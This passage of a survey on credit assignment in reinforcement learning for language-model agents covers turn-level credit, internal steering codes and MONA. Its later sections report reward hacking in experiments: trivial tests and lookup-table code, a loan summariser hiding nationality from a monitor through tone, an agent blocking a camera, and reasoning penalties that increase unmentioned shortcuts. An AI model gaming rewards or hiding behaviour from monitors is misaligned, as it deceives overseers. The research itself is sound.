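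Over many samples, part of this error cancels. A token that raises the estimates after it also raises the turn's average, so it gains credit. With an exact critic and turns of equal length L, the average update weights the true advantage of token j by 1 + α(L − j)/L. Early tokens in a turn get up to 1 + α times the weight of the last one. The agent writes its reasoning before the command, so on average VETTA shifts weight toward the reasoning.

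The table compares success rates, in per cent, from Chen and colleagues' own training runs. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. They tested it both with a reward only for solving the puzzle and with extra rewards along the way. Turn-PPO uses one value, one advantage and one importance ratio per turn.

| Method | Unit of the advantage | Sokoban, final reward | Sokoban, extra rewards | ScienceWorld |
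|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | attempt | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | attempt and action | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO | token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | turn and token | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Moving from tokens to turns made much more difference than adding token adjustments to turns. GiGPO did far better than GRPO when the only reward came at the end, but worse when there were extra rewards, so comparing actions from recurring states does not always help. Each score comes from one trained model, and testing the same model repeatedly does not show how much results vary between training runs.

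VETTA's smaller lead over Turn-PPO may also come from its critic, which keeps only the first two layers of the original model, while Turn-PPO's keeps all of them. In separate tests of VETTA, a two-layer critic gave better results than a 28-layer one and cut the time spent on the critic by about 90 per cent.

A test on WebShop kept the two-layer critic and changed only how credit reached the policy and which outputs the critic learned. Success was 68.0 per cent with turn credit alone, 72.8 with VETTA's combination, and 55.0 when the two advantages were added without centring. The result depends heavily on α, so a designer has to find a suitable value for each task. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased average success on WebShop from 59.7 to 73.8 per cent but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9 to 79.8.

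### Credit for reasoning and credit for commands

Only the command at the end of a turn affects the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that commands made up 3 to 15 per cent of the tokens that untrained agents wrote. The rest was mostly reasoning, so reasoning receives most of the update when all tokens are weighted equally.

The policy gradient gives no reason to exclude reasoning tokens from the update, because a turn's log-probability includes them as well as the command. If the model reasons that the agent should go up and then writes "Up" with 99 per cent probability, the reasoning has largely determined the command, so most of the credit belongs to the reasoning.

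He and colleagues argue that the useful signal is nevertheless concentrated in the commands. They measured each token's *energy*,

E = −log Σ exp(fᵥ)

where fᵥ is the score that a frozen copy of the original model gives to word v before it converts scores to probabilities. They treat high energy as a sign of uncertainty. This is only approximately right, because adding the same number to every score changes the energy but not the probabilities.

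Across Sokoban puzzles, the average energy of command tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied over 16 attempts at the same puzzle. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was close to zero. Energy in the commands therefore helps predict which puzzles the agent solves only some of the time, but these correlations don't measure how much the reasoning affects the result. Averaging over nearly 200 reasoning tokens could also hide a few informative ones.

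One of the paper's examples suggests that reasoning can matter a great deal. The agent could have solved a Sokoban puzzle by pushing the box down twice, but it wrote that the target was directly above it and then moved right and up. The mistake first appeared in the reasoning, which led to the wrong moves.

The ActFocus method multiplies the loss for reasoning tokens by 0.1 and gives command tokens a weight between 1 and 1.5 that rises with their energy. In a typical Sokoban turn, this increases the commands' share of the total weight from 4 per cent to about a third. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sudoku and a 3-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses slippery ice. In WebShop, success here means buying a product that matches the request.

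| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, equal weights | 26.2 | 16.6 | 81.2 | 22.7 |
| PPO, ActFocus | 37.5 | 27.0 | 95.7 | 36.7 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, equal weights, best point in training | 17.8 | 26.2 | 70.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, ActFocus | 23.2 | 6.8 | 79.5 | 51.6 |
| GRPO, ActFocus, best point in training | 23.2 | 19.1 | 80.9 | 51.6 |

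With GRPO, most of the final advantage came from avoiding a collapse late in training. At their peaks, the two weightings differed by 5 to 10 points, and equal weights were ahead on FrozenLake. The effect of energy is less certain than the effect of the lower weight on reasoning. With PPO on WebShop, equal weights for all command tokens gave 29.7 per cent success and energy weights gave 36.7. The test used 256 shopping requests, so chance could explain part of the seven-point gap.

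Experiments that varied the weight on reasoning give more direct evidence on this question. The best weight was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop, where training eventually collapsed when the weight was zero. The agent needed some credit to pass between steps to maintain its reasoning, although designers sometimes cut off that credit on purpose. A low weight may help mainly by reducing noise, since hundreds of reasoning tokens may add more noise than signal when a small model reasons poorly.

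Other methods credit reasoning differently. SeeUPO and VETTA let it share the turn's credit. FACTOR gives it the advantage of the whole attempt and gives individual credits only to commands, so reasoning that led to a bad command in a successful attempt still earns positive credit. POAD's household agents wrote no reasoning to credit. Of these studies, only He and colleagues' varied the weight on reasoning while leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Their results favour a reduced share over both full credit and none, but only for models with at most 3 billion parameters.

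### What the comparisons hold equal

These methods use different amounts of computation, and some also run the environment more often. The table shows what the main comparisons hold constant.

| Comparison | Kept equal | Main difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| ActFocus and equal weights | attempts and running time | none |
| FACTOR and a longer SERL run | GPU time | FACTOR uses more environment interactions |
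| SeeUPO and GRPO | attempts and number of GPUs | SeeUPO takes about 1.5 times as long per step |
| SeeUPO and PPO | attempts | SeeUPO uses about a quarter to a third less GPU time |
| VETTA and other methods on Sokoban and ScienceWorld | attempts | size or absence of the critic |

ActFocus comes closest to a comparison at equal compute, because it changes only the weights in the loss and takes the energies from a frozen model that training may already use for other purposes. The longer SERL run had 188 training steps instead of 150, to match the GPU time FACTOR uses for continuations. FACTOR still led by 1.6 points on ALFWorld, 1.8 on WebShop and 3.6 on ScienceWorld.

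In its standard form, FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many environment interactions as ordinary SERL. Interactions are fast in a simulator, so training takes only 1.25 times as long. They would take longer if each command ran a slow test suite. FACTOR also has to restore earlier states, which may be impossible on a live website. Using fewer continuations keeps part of the benefit. In a test with one training run per setting, a single continuation from one point in each attempt gave an average gain of 1.3 points with 1.4 times the interactions, compared with 2.9 points for the standard eight.

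## Acting on a model's internal state instead of its tokens

The agents in the previous section received credit for each turn but still explored by sampling one token at a time. If success requires a long series of correct steps in an unfamiliar order, such sampling may never reach it, and without a reward, no credit assignment rule can help. An alternative is to leave the trained model unchanged and learn to adjust the numbers it computes internally, so that one choice influences many outputs. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) tested this approach, which they call *internal reinforcement learning*, on two simulated tasks.

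### Two tasks with hidden subgoals

In the first task, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid must step on coloured cells in a fixed order. The cells, walls and starting point change in every episode. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, and the only reward is a 1 for completing the order within 100 moves. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does the same on a smaller board. Each of its actions sets the torques on eight joints, and an episode can last 500 steps. The agent's observations do not reveal the order, so it has to learn it from the reward.

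The researchers first trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of skilled agents, which had no rewards or subgoal labels. In the grid world, the recordings covered 16 tasks, each with three subgoals, such as visiting colour 0 and then colour 1. The test task has six subgoals, and none of its transitions between subgoals occurs in the recorded tasks.

The trained network had learned to represent the subgoals, since simple classifiers could partly recover the current one from the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The researchers then used subgoal labels to train one matrix U per subgoal, which changes the stream from e to e + Ue halfway through the network. When they applied these matrices in the right order, the network completed the new tasks at a high rate without any retraining, so the remaining problem was to find that order.

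### A second network with a switch

The *metacontroller* is a second network that learns to produce such matrices without labels. At each step it proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers. A switch, with an output β between 0 and 1, then mixes the proposal with the previous code:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

A decoder turns the code z into a matrix U. If β is close to 0, the old code stays in use, and if β is close to 1, the new one replaces it.

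The metacontroller trains on recordings and learns to make the frozen first network's predictions more accurate. The part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including later steps, because an agent's first few steps rarely reveal where it is going. A penalty keeps the proposals close to a standard normal distribution, so that codes sampled from this distribution later produce sensible behaviour. The switch receives only past steps. Although the training objective did not include subgoals, the switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed.

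The codes steer the ant imperfectly. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" partway through an episode, the ant reached its goal 36 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent without the code.

For reinforcement learning, a new policy that has no access to future steps replaces the part that proposes codes. The policy reads the frozen network's activations and picks a code, which influences the network's actions until the switch passes a threshold. The policy then receives the reward accumulated over those steps and picks another code. Training changes only this policy, so by Sutton and Barto's rule the frozen network, the decoder and the switch all belong to the environment.

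With well-timed switches, the policy makes about six decisions in the grid world instead of up to 100, and about four in the ant task instead of up to 500. Each code works like an option rather than an open-loop action chunk, because the frozen network still responds to every new observation.

### A good start is not enough

The researchers compared the full method with four others, running each method three times on each of ten pretrained networks, for 30 runs per method. One, an adaptation of GRPO, trained the pretrained network directly on its ordinary actions. Another, CompILE, is an earlier method that also learns longer actions from unlabelled recordings but does not use a pretrained network's internal representations. The table shows GRPO and three versions of internal reinforcement learning.

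| Method | When the code changes | Success at the start | Learned within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on ordinary actions | no code | about one in a million | no |
| Switch forced at every step | every step | high compared with ordinary actions | no |
| Both networks trained together | usually once, at the start | close to zero | no |
| Full method | when the subgoal changes | highest | yes |

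CompILE failed too. GRPO's failure is weak evidence about credit assignment, because GRPO makes no update from a batch without a success, and at a success rate of one in a million, a run of a million episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no successes.

The version that switches codes at every step is more informative. Its policy also chooses codes and uses the same learning algorithm. Its random codes succeeded far more often than random actions, so exploration had improved, but the policy could not learn from these early successes to succeed more often. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that keeping each code for longer helps the agent both reach success and learn from it.

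The number of random choices probably explains this. In a 60-step grid-world episode, a policy that switches at every step draws 60 codes, or 480 random numbers, while one that switches only between subgoals draws six codes, or 48 numbers. The update gives every code in an episode the same advantage, so gradient noise grows with the number of choices, as described earlier. All else being equal, the first policy's gradient has about ten times the variance.

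The comparison was not fully controlled, though. The researchers forced the switch while training the metacontroller as well as during reinforcement learning. The metacontroller's codes may therefore describe single moves instead of subgoals, which would make them harder to learn from for a different reason. The full method also started with a higher success rate. The experiment shows that better exploration alone was not enough, but it does not measure how much of the remaining difference comes from credit assignment.

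### Two routes from the reward to the code

The paper also compares two ways of crediting a code on paper, with identical episodes for both. Suppose the policy draws a single code z = μ + ε at the start, where μ is the network's output and ε is random noise of variance 1. The first route treats the policy as one more layer of the model. It computes the ordinary policy gradient for the actions and passes it back through the frozen network to the code:

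R · Σₜ ∇z log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) · ∇μ

where R is the final reward and ∇z is the gradient with respect to the code. Internal reinforcement learning treats the code itself as the action. The log-probability of z is −(z − μ)²/2 plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to μ is z − μ, which is ε. The update is therefore

R · ε · ∇μ

The first formula has a noisy term for every step, while the second has one however long the code lasts. For example, suppose z is a single number that sets the average of 100 successive commands, each with its own noise of variance 1. The first formula multiplies the reward by the sum of 100 noise terms, which has a variance of 100. The second multiplies it by ε, which has a variance of 1. Both estimates have the same average.

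The second route is not always less noisy. If the code shifted each command's average by only 0.1z, the first sum would also have a variance of 1. The first route can also use the frozen network's gradients to find which way to move the code, while the noise of the second grows with the number of entries in the code. If the code changes at every step, the second formula gains a noise term per step, which fits the failure of the version with the forced switch. Internal reinforcement learning therefore has the advantage when codes are small and last a long time.

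The researchers did not test the first route as a baseline. *INTACT* (2026) applies that route to a language model. An encoder adds vectors to the input of the frozen language model, and the reward trains the encoder through the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

### Why the first network has to stay frozen

Training both networks together, so that the first could adapt to the codes, destroyed the useful codes. For most strengths of the penalty, the switch jumped only once, at the beginning of the episode.

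When the first network is frozen, predictions improve sharply once the codes carry enough information to change at every subgoal, so a wide range of penalty strengths produces codes that do this. The sharp improvement disappears when both networks are trained together. For the ant, joint training started from the pretrained network, so a lack of pretraining cannot explain the result there.

With a single code for the whole episode, the policy makes only one decision, which should make credit assignment easy. Success after reinforcement learning still stayed close to zero, probably because each code stands for a complete sequence from the recordings, so the policy can't put the subgoals in a new order.

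### How far the result reaches

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the size of their method's advantage reflects a controlled setting. They built both tasks from subgoals with clear boundaries, and each environment had only one test task, made up of subgoals already in the recordings. The metacontroller also found better codes when the recorded agents behaved almost optimally, and recordings of people or text from the web would be much less tidy.

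Freezing a network also limits what the agent can learn. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows this for robot policies that generate movement in chunks. It adds learned directions to a frozen policy's internal activations, which makes some chunks more likely and others less likely. A chunk that had zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterwards, so steering can only reuse movements the policy could already generate.

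### Codes for whole replies in dialogue

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi had tried learned codes on dialogue systems years earlier, in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), but their purpose was to stop reinforcement learning from ruining a system's language. When every word is an action, the update can raise the reward by changing the words, and systems had drifted into incomprehensible text.

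One dialogue system first picks a *latent action*, a code learned from human dialogues, and a decoder then turns the code into a reply. The best versions use ten variables with 20 possible values each, which gives about ten trillion codes. Reinforcement learning changes only the part that picks the code and leaves the decoder unchanged. A dialogue of ten 15-word replies then has ten decisions instead of 150.

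They tested the system on negotiations over books, hats and balls, and on customer requests such as booking a train. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning. Lower perplexity on human replies is better, and BLEU measures how closely the system's own replies match the human ones.

| Measure | Word by word | Latent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, reward | 3.75 → 7.61 | 2.65 → 7.27 |
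| Negotiation, perplexity | 5.23 → 8.23 | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| Negotiation, number of different replies | 109 → 5 | 58 → 202 |
| Requests, success in per cent | 61.0 → 79.1 | 57.4 → 79.2 |
| Requests, perplexity | 3.98 → 17.11 | 4.05 → 5.22 |
| Requests, BLEU | 18.9 → 1.4 | 19.1 → 12.8 |

Both methods reached similar rewards, but the word-by-word systems did so by exploiting the tests. The negotiation system repeated its demand for the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. The system for customer requests produced strings of train numbers and dates that satisfied the scoring program. Mixing in ordinary training on human dialogues improved the language but limited the reward.

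These results are weak evidence about credit assignment. The latent-action system made far fewer decisions but did not earn clearly more reward. In the customer requests, its replies did not alter the rest of the conversation, so it never had to trace a success back through the effects of an earlier reply. The main benefit was better language. Zhao and colleagues shortened the horizon and fixed the decoder at the same time, and the fixed decoder is at least as likely to have caused the improvement.

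They also tried continuous codes, but the system learned less well and training often diverged. They suspect that exploration led to codes the decoder hadn't been trained on. The Google method uses continuous codes successfully, but its codes have eight numbers, while the dialogue system's had 200. The Google paper argues that larger codes make the gradient noisier, so size may partly explain the difference in results.

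### One code for every token

Later work brought latent actions to large language models but usually assigned one latent action, or code, to each token. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama-3.1-8B this way in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*. During training, one network assigns a code to the next token, and the language model learns to produce that token from the code and the preceding text. A policy then learns to choose codes without access to the next token. Reinforcement learning trains this policy while the language model stays fixed.

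The latent-action model already led the baseline before reinforcement learning. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths data, it scored 41.0 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark and the baseline scored 36.0. After reinforcement learning, they scored 42.4 and 38.2. The latent-action model had also trained on an extra 200 billion tokens of text, some of it mathematical, while learning its codes.

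*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that converse about images. At each step, the policy picks one of 128 codes instead of one of 152,000 tokens. A language model scored the replies against reference answers, with 1 meaning equally good. With GRPO, latent actions raised the average score from 0.831 to 0.893 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.863 to 0.885 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Replies sampled for the same prompt also varied more. Part of the gain may come from the additional image and text data used to learn the codes.

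A 200-token reply still takes 200 decisions in both systems. The codes change how the policy explores but not how many decisions share credit for the reward, so both systems resemble the Google version that switches at every step. Unlike that version, they learned, probably because their models already earned rewards often before reinforcement learning began.

### Reinforcing hidden reasoning

Some language models do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of written text. Many produce these vectors deterministically, which leaves reinforcement learning with no alternatives to compare. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows that adding randomness can lower accuracy. CoLaR, a model that compresses its reasoning into such vectors, solved 40.1 per cent of a set of school maths problems in its deterministic form. The random form that GRPO requires solved 23.3 per cent before reinforcement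 learning.

Two other methods try to make random variations more useful. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) learns a distribution of changes to the vectors and samples from it during training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that the space of vectors must be smooth for exploration to work. It smooths the space using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a regular space of codes.

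A model can also learn when to reason internally. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), reinforcement learning halved how often an 8-billion-parameter model switched to internal reasoning and nearly doubled its accuracy when it did. The paper attributes this to the model learning to switch only where it helped. The content of the vectors used in internal reasoning seems to matter less. On problems the model had solved with internal reasoning, setting these vectors to zero lowered accuracy by 66.7 points, but replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5.

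None of these studies tests a frozen language model with learned codes that each last for many tokens, the combination that succeeded in the Google experiments. *OLLM* (2026), which has a similar aim, adds learned options to a language model and reports better answers on maths problems, but it leaves reinforcement learning over those options to future work.

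## Choosing which actions a reward may reach

Most of the methods described so far are meant to trace a reward back to every action that helped to earn it, but sometimes a designer wants to prevent this. If the reward is a flawed measure of the designer's goal, a policy can learn *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject. In a multi-step hack, an early action may earn little itself but make a later reward easier to get. Ordinary training teaches the policy such a plan by crediting the early action for the later reward.

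*MONA*, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, blocks that credit at the end of each step (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

### Stopping credit at a boundary

In one task, a language model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code to solve the problem. The code's reward is the fraction of those tests it passes. A second model scores the tests for correctness, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the code's reward. The second model is not instructed to check whether the tests cover the whole problem, so the first model can write trivial tests and then code that passes only those.

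Suppose careful tests score 0.9 and the code passes 60 per cent of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the code passes all of them.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit to tests, ordinary training | Credit to tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training credits the tests with both their own score and the code's reward, which favours trivial tests. MONA credits the tests only with their own score, which slightly favours careful tests, and uses the code's reward to train only the code.

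More generally, ordinary training credits an action with r + V(s′), its immediate reward plus the return expected from the next state. MONA replaces the second term:

r + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. In the example, the test score serves as the approval. An agent can still learn a long plan this way if each step looks useful to the overseer.

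The program collects complete attempts as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the approval, and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero at each boundary between steps. The model still writes token by token.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. Because the agent has an incentive to influence approval, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The proof covers only incentives, so a policy may still set up a later hack by chance or because of habits from earlier training.

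### How much fits into one step

If the model wrote the tests and the code in a single output, and training treated it as one step, MONA would credit the trivial tests with 1.08 and the careful ones with 0.69. The tokens and rewards would be the same as before, but MONA would reinforce the hack.

Even with two steps, the agent can hack the second by writing code that looks up each tested input and returns the expected answer. One of MONA's developers said in an interview that this sometimes happened in the experiments (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). A penalty on long code discouraged it. MONA also cannot prevent a chatbot from flattering its users, because flattery takes only one reply.

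Lindner argued that hacks within one step are easier to detect, because an agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. This holds only if the steps are small. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They say this size is uncertain for a very capable agent and may be very restrictive. A turn is a natural step for a language agent, but it can contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning as well as a command.

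A designer can also let each reward credit only the actions taken within a fixed number of steps before it. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks. In one small constructed decision problem, however, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

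Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on the programming task, using the same rewards and ten runs of each. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the agent and told it to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

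Filan asked why MONA did not also produce trivial tests, since these are correct too. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably rated comprehensive tests somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had rated both kinds equally, the reward would not have favoured comprehensive tests, and the outcome would have depended on what the trained model already tended to write. The researchers did not test that case. MONA can thus work even if the overseer does not recognise the hack, as long as the overseer rates the hack's first step lower than the alternative.

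The second task tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application, and the monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary, earning 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. In the invented data, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right decision 70 per cent of the time, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

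MONA reached about 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded it while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, and its later decision relied on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and MONA's hardly changed. They ran each method five times.

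The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

Another experiment kept MONA's boundary but changed the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. The boundary no longer helped, because the approval credited the summary with the later reward. In the extreme case, where the approval equals the return that actually follows, r + approval is the ordinary credit and MONA becomes ordinary training.

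The third task, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent moves boxes on a 4-by-4 grid, earning 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. With PPO, ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5 per cent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, while MONA produced no hacks and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

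To test whether MONA succeeded merely by steering exploration away from the hack, the researchers started from a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in credit mattered, since the agent had already found the hack.

The approval in these PPO runs was unrealistically good because the researchers computed it by solving the game with a corrected reward that penalised the second box. In separate experiments without PPO, they added noise to the approval, and the agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well. Longer horizons also made hacking more common, though even with considerable noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer will rarely know how many steps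 the shortest hack takes.

Ordinary training does not always produce a multi-step hack. In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such schemes but settled on bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did.

### What the boundary costs

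An agent that gets no credit for later success cannot learn from success that its overseer did not foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For current systems they prefer better monitoring to MONA, which they present as preparation for systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

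How much performance MONA loses depends on the approval. If the approval is the return an expert would expect from the next state, MONA picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that always does this earns at least as much reward as the expert, and it is optimal if the expert is. These guarantees apply to the specified reward, so they are useful only to the extent that this reward is correct.

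Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. An overseer who judges an action by its prospects has to predict where it will lead, and an agent can learn to exploit mistakes in those predictions. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of a book because they expect a bestseller, without noticing that it is the start of a piece of propaganda. The agent would then learn to begin a harmful long-term plan even though each update covers only one step. MONA's proof allows for this, since the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

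Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The absence of hacks is weak evidence of safety because the agent had learned to do very little. Heath's approval also requires examples labelled as hacks, while MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer cannot recognise them.

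### Rewards that reach the reasoning

A designer can also let a reward reach too many actions. Language models often write out their reasoning before a solution and, as with the agents discussed earlier, a reward for the solution also changes the reasoning that led to it. A penalty on the wording of the reasoning applies to the reasoning tokens directly, so the model can reduce the penalty without changing the solution.

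Suppose an honest attempt has a 60 per cent chance of earning 1, a shortcut always earns 1, and a detected shortcut loses 0.5. The table shows the average reward when the program checks the solution for shortcuts and when it checks the reasoning for them.

| Behaviour | Penalty based on the solution | Penalty based on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
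| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first penalty makes honesty the best choice. The second makes silence the best choice.

Google measured a change of this kind in an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

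If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start would have become 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop in wording would therefore greatly overstate the fall in mentioned shortcuts. The model may have written less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

This small run, which was not part of any production model, shows that pressure on the reasoning can coincide with more hidden shortcuts in a real language model. In another comparable run, Google kept the reasoning hidden from the training signal and the wording stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change in wording. The pressure may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, which training on the task alone might have produced. A single pair of runs also cannot show how much the effect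 varies by chance, or how large it would be with another model, task or strength of pressure. The figures depend on how accurately Google's tests recognised shortcuts and mentions of them.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not keep it honest. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can favour reasoning that rationalises a violation, even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning, provided that the violation increases expected reward. With an imperfect monitor, it often does. In the paper's example, a penalty based on the solution makes honesty the best choice only if the monitor catches more than 80 per cent of shortcuts. Baum adds that further training can teach an agent to evade the monitor. Baum analyses incentives and does not estimate how often real training has this effect.

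A MONA boundary between the reasoning and the solution would stop the solution's reward from shaping the reasoning. It would not remove the shortcut in the example, because the model could take the shortcut entirely within the solution step, where it would still earn 1, compared with an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt. The reasoning would also need another source of credit for being useful. If an overseer supplied that credit by judging the text, the model would again have a reason to write what the overseer likes to read.
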